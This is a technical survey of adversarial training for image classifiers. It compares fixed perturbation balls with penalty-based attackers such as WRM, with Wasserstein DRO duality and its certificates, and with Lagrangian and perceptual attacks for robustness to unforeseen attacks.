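# Relaxing the fixed perturbation ball in adversarial training: penalty-based and soft threat models

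## Adversarial training with a fixed ball, and what a relaxation changes

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, on inputs that an attacking algorithm has altered to make the classifier fail. It is meant to protect against adversarial examples, which differ only slightly from ordinary inputs but which the network gets wrong. In the standard version, the attacker may alter each training image up to a limit that is the same for every image. Since about 2017, researchers have proposed alternatives to that limit, such as penalizing the attacker for larger changes or setting a separate limit for each image. They hope to recover accuracy on ordinary images, or to gain protection against unforeseen attacks, with little loss on the standard test.

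### Measuring a perturbation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarises early work on adversarial examples by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, some altered images looked identical to the originals, and an image that fooled one network often fooled others with a different architecture or different training data. Szegedy's group also tried training on such images, which helped, but searching for each one took too much computation to be practical at the time.

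Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as bird, deer and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity radius of 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255, about 0.031. Changing all 3,072 numbers by that much gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74. For comparison, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives 3.61 as the smallest L2 distance between differently labelled images in a sample of 10,000 from CIFAR-10.

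### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the training problem in the form from which most later work starts:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label and δ for the perturbation. The loss L is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. The ball around x is the set of all x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the radius. The inner maximisation searches the ball for the perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

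For the inner problem Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts at a random point in the ball, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and moves every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

The symbol Π means projection back onto the ball. Under L-infinity, this only requires clipping each entry of δ to the interval from −ε to ε, as *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) explains. The attack then repeats the gradient step and projection. A single step of full size ε is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With N steps per image, training takes roughly N times as long as usual.

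PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because a neural network's loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that higher peaks, if they exist, are hard to reach by following gradients. The optimiser then treats the altered image PGD produces as an ordinary training example and updates θ on it. Danskin's theorem justifies this step when the loss is smooth and the maximiser is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the training loss still fell steadily.

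Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack at a stated radius. With ordinary training, the large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 95.2%. Adversarial training at 8/255 lowered this to 87.3% and gave a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The same adversarially trained network scored 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 56.1% under FGSM, so robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

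That weakness led Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, to build AutoAttack. Plain PGD can fail for dull reasons. Its step size may be wrong for the model, or the network may be so confident that the gradient of its loss rounds to zero and the attack has nothing to follow. AutoAttack runs four attacks and needs no tuning from the defender:

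- a version of PGD that halves its own step when progress stalls, on the usual cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that stays unchanged when a network scales its outputs up or down;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They offered the ensemble as a minimum test, and a model that passes may still be fooled by an attack designed specifically against that model.

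### The case against one radius

Clean accuracy falls as the training radius grows. *SORA* (2026) reports that with N-FGSM, a cheap one-step training method, it drops from 87.4% at 4/255 to 79.1% at 8/255 and 61.2% at 16/255. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) attributes much of the loss to using the same radius for every image. It gives the example of a CIFAR-10 bird whose 8/255 ball contains images of deer. A network that predicts "bird" throughout that ball will misclassify those deer if they appear at test time. Another training image, a deer far from any class boundary, would tolerate a much larger perturbation, so training at 8/255 makes the network less robust around that image than it could be.

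Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, state the harm more formally. They split the perturbations in the inner maximum into those that preserve the true label and those that change it. Training on the second kind with the original label amounts to training on wrong labels.

Distances between actual images suggest that this hardly ever happens at 8/255. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from every CIFAR-10 training image to its nearest neighbour of another class. The smallest was 0.212 in L-infinity, nearly seven times the radius, so no two balls around differently labelled training images touch. They also prove that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius r, and they conclude that the fault lies with current training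 methods. The proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier to work on new images.

However, distances between photographs in a data set don't account for the images that an attack can create. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked three people and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had succeeded against their best network. They classed 727 as invalid because fewer than two of the four labellers named the original class and no person named it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. The study is small, the three people were members of the research team, and the attack targeted a single, unusually robust network. Still, 727 of 10,000 test images is too many to dismiss as a few odd cases, and the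 result supports Balaji and colleagues on the narrower point that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what a picture shows.

Fixed balls can also make training harder when all the labels in them are correct, because a boundary that avoids every ball is more complicated than one that only separates the images. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to one class. A weaker attack may help such networks.

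### A limit or a price

Setting a price in place of a limit is one way to let the size of the perturbation vary. The two attackers solve:

- constrained: maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- penalised: maximise L(x + δ) − γ‖δ‖²

The multiplier γ is the penalty per unit of squared distance, so a larger γ gives a weaker attacker. Adversarial attacks have used this kind of penalty from the start. Szegedy's group wanted to find the nearest misclassified image, which is a constrained problem. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they found it too hard to solve directly, so they minimised a weighted sum of squared distance and loss, searching for the right weight.

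If the loss is linear near x, we can calculate the difference exactly. Let g be the L2 norm of the loss gradient at x. An attacker that moves x by an L2 distance s raises the loss most by moving in the direction of the gradient, and the increase is gs.

Under a ball constraint, the attacker moves the full distance ε to the edge and gains εg. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general version, in which g becomes the dual norm of the gradient. For an L-infinity ball, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

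Under a penalty, the attacker maximises gs − γs². The derivative, g − 2γs, is zero at s = g/(2γ). At that point the loss rises by g²/(2γ) and the penalty is g²/(4γ), so the net gain is g²/(4γ).

Take γ = 4, a ball of radius 0.25, and two images with gradient norms 2 and 0.4.

| Gradient norm | Attacker | Distance moved | Rise in loss | Charge | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ball | 0.25 | 0.50 | none | 0.50 |
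| 2 | penalty | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | ball | 0.25 | 0.10 | none | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | penalty | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both attackers apply the same perturbation to the steep image. Setting ε = g/(2γ) makes them match on any one image with a nonzero gradient. The ball attacker still moves the flat image by the full 0.25, while the penalised attacker barely moves it.

The two attackers also diverge during training, because adversarial training flattens the loss. If the steep image's gradient norm g falls from 2 to 1, the penalised step halves to 0.125 and the net gain drops to a quarter, 0.0625, while the ball attacker keeps moving 0.25. With a fixed penalty weight, the attacker therefore weakens as the defence improves. The ball adds a term proportional to g to the training loss, while the penalty adds one proportional to g². As the loss around an image flattens, the pressure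 to flatten it further fades under the penalty but stays constant under the ball.

Using a single penalty weight is not equivalent to choosing a radius for each image. The penalised attacker goes furthest where the loss is steep, and steep images will often be near a boundary, because if the network's lead for the right class shrinks twice as fast with distance, the boundary is about half as far away. These are the images for which Balaji and colleagues want a smaller radius. A single penalty weight can also be as poor a fit as a single radius. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) studied a penalised attack that seeks the nearest misclassified image. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the best weight between distance and misclassification ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of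 about 65,000.

The linear approximation is accurate only near x. Farther away, the loss curves, and the penalised search can get stuck at a local maximum, just as PGD can. For a smooth loss, a large enough penalty weight prevents this because the penalty outweighs the loss's curvature, but it also shrinks the perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that a weight this large keeps the altered images so close to the originals that training is nearly the same as ordinary training.

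### What can take the radius's place

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) derives the basic penalised attacker, WRM, from a limit on how far the whole data distribution may move, and can certify a bound on the loss. Other work keeps a fixed multiplier on the penalty and aims at robustness to attacks absent from training. UDR replaces the hard edge of the ball with a penalty. A shared limit on total perturbation lets the attacker change one image heavily and leave the next alone. Entropy and divergence terms soften the worst case, so that training uses a range of harmful perturbations instead of only the worst one. Transport maps move many images jointly, which helps when the penalty is small and the search is hard. DDN and MMA train on points at the decision boundary, wherever it lies. Several rules give each training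 example its own radius and revise it during training. A last group limits how much loss the attack may cause and treats its size as secondary.

All of these change the attacker used in training. The attacker used in testing is chosen separately and is nearly always still limited to a fixed ball. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, still call 8/255 the standard evaluation budget on CIFAR-10. The training and test radii can differ even in standard adversarial training. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes training at 1.1 and 1.2 times 8/255 and testing at 8/255, which made plain adversarial training slightly more robust. Attacks with the same radius can also differ in strength. Wong and colleagues trained a network with FGSM at 8/255, starting each attack from the unaltered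 image. The network had a clean accuracy of 85.18% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under PGD at the same radius.

Testing every method on the same fixed ball makes their results comparable, but it puts relaxed methods at a disadvantage. Robustness beyond 8/255 does not raise the score. A method that trains with a smaller radius on ambiguous images loses accuracy when AutoAttack perturbs those images by the full 8/255, even if the result no longer looks like its label. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed such invalid images from the benchmark, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, a larger difference than many papers report between training methods.

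## WRM, which charges the attacker for squared distance

WRM, which Sinha and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains a model against an attacker that maximises the loss minus γ times the squared L2 distance between the original and perturbed inputs. The method comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst data distribution near the observed one. If the network is smooth enough and γ is high enough, the defender can reliably find the worst perturbation and compute an upper limit on the average loss.

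### The distance between two data distributions

An attacker who alters a data set turns one distribution of images into another, and DRO needs a measure of how far apart the two are. The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of moving one distribution onto the other. A coupling M is a plan for the move. It specifies how much of the weight at each point z of the first distribution goes to each point z′ of the second. The distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

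W(P, Q) = min over couplings M of the average over (z, z′) from M of c(z, z′)

Each point z is an image together with its label. WRM sets the cost c to the squared L2 distance between the images when the labels agree and to infinity when they differ, so the attacker can alter images but not labels. An infinite cost on changes outside one patch of the image can also confine the attack to that patch. Sinha and colleagues do not take the square root of the average cost, as many texts do, so a budget in their notation is a squared length. If an attacker moves one image by 0.25 and another by 0.05, the average cost is (0.0625 + 0.0025)/2, or 0.0325.

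DRO trains against every distribution within a budget ρ of the data distribution P₀:

min over θ of max over {P : W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ} of the average over z from P of ℓ(θ; z)

Here ℓ is the loss and θ the network's weights, as before. The budget limits only the average squared distance, so the attacker can leave most images unchanged and move a few a long way.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) treats the fixed ball as the extreme case of such a problem. The Wasserstein distance of order p averages the p-th power of the distance moved and takes the p-th root. WRM's squared distance corresponds to p = 2. A higher p gives more weight to the longest moves, and at p = ∞ only the longest move counts, so every image must stay within the radius. For a given radius, the worst-case loss stays the same or falls as p rises, so a fixed-ball attacker is no stronger than any other in the family, including the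 one with p = 2.

### From a budget to a price

Searching every distribution within the budget looks hopeless, because a distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom. A duality theorem gets round this. Define the penalised loss at an example z₀ as

φγ(θ; z₀) = max over z of [ ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) ]

The theorem then states that

max over {P : W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ} of the average loss = min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + the average of φγ(θ; z₀) over z₀ from P₀ ]

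The left side is the worst average loss that an attacker can cause with budget ρ. On the right, the attacker works on each example separately, and only the penalty weight γ links the examples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) describes the theorem's main use as reducing an infinite-dimensional problem to a search over a single number, as long as one can compute the average penalised loss.

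*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) derives the result from the shape of V(ρ), the worst average loss at budget ρ. A larger budget never hurts the attacker, so V never decreases. V is also concave, meaning that extra budget brings diminishing returns. This is because an attacker can combine two plans with different budgets by applying each to half of the weight at every point. The combined plan uses the average of the two budgets and produces the average of the two losses, so V at the midpoint budget is at least that average loss.

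If a penalty of γ per unit of squared distance replaces the fixed budget, the attacker chooses the ρ that maximises V(ρ) − γρ. The examples no longer share a budget, so this maximum equals the average of φγ. For every γ, the line γρ + average φγ therefore lies on or above the curve V. Because V is concave, at any budget above zero the lowest of these lines touches V. The γ of that line is the slope of V at that point, which is the rate at which a slightly larger budget would increase the loss.

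The proof by Zhang and colleagues works for any measurable loss and transport cost, under a technical measurability condition. Sinha and colleagues' version assumes continuity. Neither requires the loss to be concave in the image, so the theorem holds for neural networks, though φγ is hard to compute for them.

If the loss is exactly linear around each of the two images with gradient norms 2 and 0.4, and γ = 4, the attacker moves them by 0.25 and 0.05. The average squared distance is 0.0325, as computed above. The net gains are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13, so the right side of the theorem gives a rise in average loss of 4 × 0.0325 + 0.13 = 0.26. The actual rises of 0.50 and 0.02 also average 0.26, so no other attack with the same average squared distance raises the average loss more. If the limit on average squared distance is raised to 0.0625, γ = 4 gives an upper bound of 0.38. The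 true worst case is 0.36, which the formula reaches at γ ≈ 2.9.

WRM keeps γ fixed throughout training and so does not control ρ. Instead, ρ depends on how far the attacker moves the inputs under that penalty, which changes as the network changes. Holding ρ fixed would require readjusting γ during training.

### When the attacker's problem has a single peak

Fixing the penalty weight γ can make the inner maximisation easy. Suppose the loss is smooth in the image, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Its upward curvature is then at most L in any direction. Subtracting the penalty γ‖z − z₀‖² adds a downward curvature of 2γ in every direction, so the penalised loss curves downward at a rate of at least 2γ − L. If γ is above L/2, this rate is positive and the penalised loss is strongly concave. It then has exactly one maximum, and gradient ascent reduces the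 distance to it by a constant factor at each step.

The threshold for γ depends on how the squared distance is scaled. Sinha and colleagues give it as γ ≥ L for any cost function that is 1-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at a rate of at least 1. Half the squared distance curves at exactly that rate, so its threshold is L. The full squared distance curves twice as fast, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give the condition as γ > L/2. If γ is below the threshold, the search may stop at a minor peak, a problem that training with transport maps tries to solve.

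Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) fall outside this theory. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The gradient of the loss jumps too, so no finite L exists and no penalty is large enough for the theory to apply. Sinha and colleagues also prove that finding the worst perturbation inside a box, such as an L-infinity ball, is NP-hard for some ReLU networks, which means that no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently. Their proof builds on a result by Guy Katz and colleagues. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the ReLU's corner with an exponential curve.

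A smooth network has a finite L, but L may be unknown and very large. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that even the simpler constant for how fast a network's output can change is NP-hard to compute, and that upper bounds on it for AlexNet, an image classifier, reach the order of a million. Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate check, which is to compute the matrix of second derivatives at each training image and see whether the penalised loss curves downward there. This check can miss upward curvature further along the attack's path.

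The guarantee also depends on the norm. A squared L-infinity penalty depends only on the largest change to any single number, so it adds no curvature in most directions and cannot make the problem strongly concave. For this penalty, Sinha and colleagues offer a heuristic that alternates a gradient step on the loss with a correction. The correction clips every entry of the perturbation to a common cap, which the algorithm recalculates at each step from γ and the current perturbation. The heuristic is therefore close to PGD with an adjustable radius. However, it lacks the convergence guarantee, and the standard CIFAR-10 test uses the L-infinity norm.

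### The training loop

Each training step of WRM has three parts:

1. Draw a training example z₀.
2. Starting from z₀, climb the penalised loss ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) by gradient ascent to an approximate maximiser ẑ.
3. Update the weights θ to reduce the ordinary loss at ẑ.

The squared-distance penalty does not depend on the weights, so it does not appear in the weight update. WRM training is very close to PGD training, except that it does not project onto a ball. It takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

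The difference is in what one can prove. When γ is above the threshold, the maximiser is unique and shifts smoothly as the weights change, so by Danskin's theorem the gradient at the exact maximiser is the true gradient of the penalised loss. Sinha and colleagues use this to show that the average squared gradient of the training objective falls in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, down to a floor set by the error in step 2's search for the maximiser. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex loss has the same rate. The result guarantees that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but this need not be the best set of weights. The constants in the bound grow without limit as γ falls towards the threshold, so a network trained with γ near the threshold may need many more updates and a more exact inner search.

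### What the certificate bounds

Because the duality theorem takes a minimum over γ, any single price already gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Sinha and colleagues turn this into a certificate for the population from which the training images came. With high probability, for every budget ρ at once,

worst average loss within ρ of the population ≤ γρ + the average of φγ over the training set + a statistical error

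Ignoring statistical error, the bound is tightest when ρ equals the average squared distance that the attacker moved the training images. In the two-image example, the bound is exact at ρ = 0.0325 and slightly loose at ρ = 0.0625.

The statistical error is the weak part of the certificate. For a network with d weights trained on n images, it scales roughly as √(d/n), so it can exceed any useful value of the loss when weights outnumber images. The paper acknowledges that the bound may be too large for security-critical work and omits the error term from the graphs of its certificate.

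A second version avoids the statistical error by applying duality directly to a set of test images:

average over the test images of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √ρ of the loss ] ≤ worst average loss within ρ of the test set ≤ γρ + the average of φγ over the test set

The left-hand quantity is the average loss under a fixed-ball attack of L2 radius √ρ. If every image moves by at most √ρ, the average squared distance is at most ρ, so the Wasserstein attacker can make the same moves. In the two-image example, a budget of 0.0325 gives a radius of 0.18. The fixed-ball attacker raises the average loss by 0.216, while the Wasserstein attacker raises it by 0.26 by using most of the budget on the steep image. A defender who trains with a penalty can therefore certify the average loss against a fixed ball.

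The certificate bounds an average loss, so it does not guarantee that the network labels any particular image correctly. With the usual cross-entropy loss, it can also bound the error rate. When the network misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the certified average is 0.1, the fixed-ball attack can cause errors on at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of the test images. A certified average above 0.69 gives no information about accuracy.

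WRM's theory does not apply to the error rate itself, because WRM requires a smooth loss. An image counts as either right or wrong, so the error jumps at the decision boundary. A bound on the worst error rate over a Wasserstein ball would also bound the error rate under a fixed ball, as Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) note in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, crediting the result to Pydi and Jog.

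Both versions of WRM's certificate also depend on finding the highest peak for every image. If gradient ascent stops at a lower one, the computed φγ is too small and the computed certificate may not be an upper bound.

Chu describes certificates that don't require smoothness. The simplest multiplies the distance budget by a constant that limits how fast the loss can rise anywhere, which is valid but often far too loose. Replacing that constant with the size of the gradient at the data gives a smaller number, but this is only an approximation for tiny budgets and can fall below the true worst case. Chu's own certificate starts with a function that gives the largest rise in loss for any training example within a given distance. Chu takes the bound from the lowest concave curve above this function. The method allows kinks and jumps in the loss, so it covers ReLU networks. Exact calculation is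 usually intractable for a deep network, so Chu builds a looser bound layer by layer, which in a regression experiment was still tighter than the simplest certificate. WRM also needs smoothness to find the worst perturbations to train on, a problem these certificates don't address.

### Results on synthetic data and MNIST

In the synthetic experiment, Sinha and colleagues drew points in the plane from a standard normal distribution, labelled them by whether they lay inside or outside a circle of radius √2, and deleted those near the circle to leave a wide gap between the two classes. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of four and two units, in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training with a one-step attack in an L2 ball, and WRM with γ = 2. When the network used ELU activations, this value of γ made the inner problem strongly concave over the training data.

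About 70% of the remaining points lie inside the circle, so a robust classifier should push its boundary outwards, away from the larger class. WRM pushed its boundary out further than the other two methods did. With ELUs, the boundary was also nearly symmetric around the centre, as the data are. With ReLUs, it bulged in some directions, as one would expect if the search sometimes missed the worst perturbation. The ELU network's certificate was almost exact near the budget the attacker used in training.

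The MNIST network had three convolutional layers with ELU activations. γ was 0.04 times the average L2 norm of an image, or about 0.37, and the attacker took 15 gradient steps. With this γ, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The comparison methods were ordinary training, PGD training, and training with one-step and iterated versions of the fast gradient attack. Each adversarial comparison method used a fixed L2 ball whose squared radius equalled the average squared distance moved by WRM's attacker.

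All five networks had a clean accuracy of at least 99%. Under PGD attacks in both L2 and L-infinity, the four adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and WRM made the fewest. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no table of accuracies. It also measures how far a penalised attacker moved each network's test images. The distances differed by orders of magnitude and were smallest for WRM, which suggests that its loss is flatter around the images.

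These results support WRM against small perturbations, but the test was weak. The PGD attack had 15 steps, and Sinha and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2018, two years before AutoAttack existed. Handwritten digits are also an easy case. Every method kept 99% clean accuracy, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a penalty preserves accuracy on harder images, where training with a fixed ball reduces it.

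WRM did worse against large perturbations. With the penalty weight halved to 0.02 times the average norm, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the training images and the gaps between the methods narrowed. WRM, still trained with its L2 penalty, matched networks trained in L-infinity balls when the training budget was small. When the budget was large, WRM was better on unaltered digits and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against large attacks, especially in L-infinity. In a separate test against one fixed attacker, each further cut in the training penalty weight improved robustness by less.

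Sinha and colleagues describe WRM as a heuristic like the others when the distance penalty is small, since its guarantees no longer hold there. A penalised attacker also weakens as training flattens the loss, which may also contribute. In the L-infinity comparison, the change of norm is a third possible cause, and the experiments do not separate the three. Sinha and colleagues also question whether large L-infinity attacks are a sensible target, since they can make an image unrecognisable to people. This objection is fair for the largest attacks, but the MNIST results do not show how WRM would perform at a moderate radius on natural images.

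A third experiment applied the same penalty to the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 time steps. During training, the attacker perturbed the state that followed each action. The robust controller and an ordinary one were then tested under different physics. With a heavier pole, the ordinary controller lasted 150 steps on average and the robust one 334. With a shorter pole, the averages were 245 and 400, and with stronger gravity, 190 and 399. Both did equally well in the original environment and in easier ones. The experiment compared the robust controller only with one that had no adversarial training, so the result shows that the penalty helps when conditions shift, but not that it works better than a fixed limit.

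### Central limit theorems and the singular cost of a hard ball

In the theory of WRM, the advantage of a soft cost is that it makes the attack easier to compute. Kim and Kwon (2026) give a statistical reason for using one in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*. They study how the robust risk calculated from n training examples varies from one sample to another. The usual tool is a central limit theorem, which shows that an estimate's random error, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution. If the variance were known, one could put error bars on the estimate.

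Kim and Kwon study the same kind of game as WRM, in which an attacker moves the data distribution and is penalized by a transport cost. A fixed ball corresponds to a cost of zero up to distance ε and infinity beyond it. They call costs of this type "too singular" for the statistical results they want. Their example has three points, each from a different class, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical moves, and ε = 1. The attacker can move all three points to the origin, where they are indistinguishable, so even the best classifier errs with probability 2/3.

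If the third point shifts even slightly to the left, the attacker can no longer move it to the origin or merge it with either of the other classes. The attacker can only merge the remaining two, and the error drops to 1/3. A finite sample always differs a little from the population, and with a hard ball a small difference can change the optimal risk by 1/3.

Kim and Kwon therefore replace the hard cost with a smoother one. Their main example is (d/ε)ᵖ, where d is distance and p is a power above 1. As p grows, this approaches the hard ball. At p = 2 it is WRM's squared-distance penalty with γ = 1/ε². Their theory assumes that the cost is continuous, symmetric and strictly convex, that it eventually grows faster than distance, and that it meets a geometric condition. Strict convexity excludes powers of the L-infinity distance, so neither this theory nor WRM's covers the norm usually used for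 CIFAR-10.

Under these assumptions they prove a central limit theorem for the optimal adversarial risk on a sample of n examples. As n grows, √n times the difference between this risk and its expected value tends to a normal distribution with mean zero. The variance of that distribution equals the variance, across examples, of the attacker's net payoff against the optimal classifier. The theorem does not rule out a difference between the expected value and the true population risk, so a bias may remain.

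Another theorem removes that gap by adding random noise to the images, both in the sample and in the population. The error around the population risk is then also asymptotically normal, but this is the risk on the noisy data. The theorem also requires a limit on how much probability the data have far from the centre.

Both theorems require the function giving the attacker's net payoff to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes, provided that each class has a density and a connected support and that the attacker leaves some of the data unmatched with the other class. For more than two classes, the central limit theorems assume uniqueness. Kim and Kwon also prove that the optimal attack is unique for any number of classes, under the same conditions on the density and support.

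The setting is also far from practical training. The classifier may be any measurable function, unrestricted by a network architecture, and the loss is one minus the probability it assigns to the correct class. Kim and Kwon list neural networks and commonly used losses as future work, so the theorems do not yet provide error bars for a network trained with WRM.

They also bound how much worse a robust classifier learned from n examples can be than the best one for the population. In d dimensions, with d at least 3, the bound on the expected gap shrinks as n^(−1/d). For MNIST's 784 pixels, halving the bound would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many images. If the data occupy a lower-dimensional set, the rate depends roughly on that set's dimension, which could be far smaller than the number of pixels.

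## A fixed-multiplier penalty for robustness to unforeseen attacks

WRM and fixed-ball training both prepare a network for small changes to pixel values. An attacker can also bend an image slightly, shift its colours or overlay artificial snow, and training against one kind of change often gives little protection against the others. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) uses a penalised attack to train for changes the defender has not anticipated. The attacker maximises the loss minus λ times the L2 norm of the perturbation, with the same λ for every image. The method grew out of two earlier attacks, one that searches for a multiplier for each image and one that penalises a learned measure of visual difference.

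### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest perturbation that makes a network choose a target class t. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The function f uses the network's logits, the scores it computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. If Zᵢ is the score for class i,

f(x′) = max( [highest Zᵢ(x′) among the classes other than t] − Z_t(x′), −κ )

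This loss falls as the target class's score approaches the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once the target's score exceeds it by κ, which Carlini and Wagner set to zero. The multiplier c applies to the loss instead of the distance, so 1/c corresponds to the penalty weight γ.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f, and cross-entropy did worst. A loss based on probabilities is almost flat around an image that the network classifies confidently, so the search needs a very large c to move away from it. The loss becomes steep nearer the boundary, and the same c makes it outweigh the distance. Logits change almost linearly along the path, so a single c can work for the whole search.

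The right c still differs between images. The attack tries 20 values by binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps for each, to find the smallest that succeeds. This is far too slow for ordinary training, but Azizmalayeri and Rohban trained a network this way on three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. As the radius of the test attack grew, the network lost accuracy faster than the three networks they compared it with. They attribute this to the training examples, which barely cross the decision boundary, whereas other attacks often push examples further past it.

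### Perceptual adversarial training

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) changed the distance measure to LPIPS, which passes two images through a neural network, normalises the outputs of its internal layers and takes the L2 distance between them. To check this measure, they showed people pairs of original and attacked photographs and asked whether the two looked the same. Across attacks, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

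Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains against the worst image within an LPIPS radius ε. Projecting onto that ball is difficult because a neural network defines its shape, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a penalty:

maximise ℓ(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x′, x) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows by λ per unit of distance beyond it. For testing, the attack (LPA) starts at λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten, up to 100, whenever the resulting image lies outside the ball. It then projects any image still outside back into the ball. The training version, Fast-LPA, drops the search and the projection. It raises λ from 1 to 10 over a single run, on the same schedule for every image, and the final image sometimes lies outside the ball.

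On CIFAR-10, PAT averaged 48.5% accuracy against types of attack it was not trained on, compared with 25.3% for training in an L2 ball. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 71.6% compared with 85.0% for L2 training. A variant that computed LPIPS with the network being trained averaged 45.6% on unseen attacks and had 82.4% clean accuracy.

### The five-step attack

Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that the penalty matters more to PAT's success than the perceptual distance does. They replaced LPIPS with the L2 norm and removed the free zone inside the ball:

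maximise ℓ(x + δ) − λ‖δ‖₂

The loss ℓ is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which for an attack without a target class is the highest wrong-class score minus the right class's score. The attack starts from random noise and takes N = 5 steps, numbered i = 0 to 4. Each step does the following:

1. Set the multiplier to λ′ = λ · 0.1^(1 − i/5) and the step size to α′ = α · 0.1^(i/5).
2. Compute the gradient g of ℓ − λ′‖δ‖₂ with respect to δ.
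3. Divide g by its largest absolute entry.
4. Add α′g to δ.

The multiplier is the same for every image, but it rises over the steps from 0.10λ to 0.63λ while the step size falls from α to 0.16α. The early steps mainly increase the loss, with little penalty on distance. The later steps shorten the perturbation, and their small size is meant to keep the image adversarial.

The algorithm never projects, but its step sizes still limit the perturbation. No pixel value can move by more than α′ in one step, and the five step sizes add up to 2.44α. Apart from the initial noise, every perturbation therefore stays within an L-infinity ball of radius 2.44α.

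Each step takes about as long as a PGD step, so the attack takes roughly half as long as the ten-step PGD common in training. It is also faster than Fast-LPA, which uses ten steps and computes LPIPS at each one.

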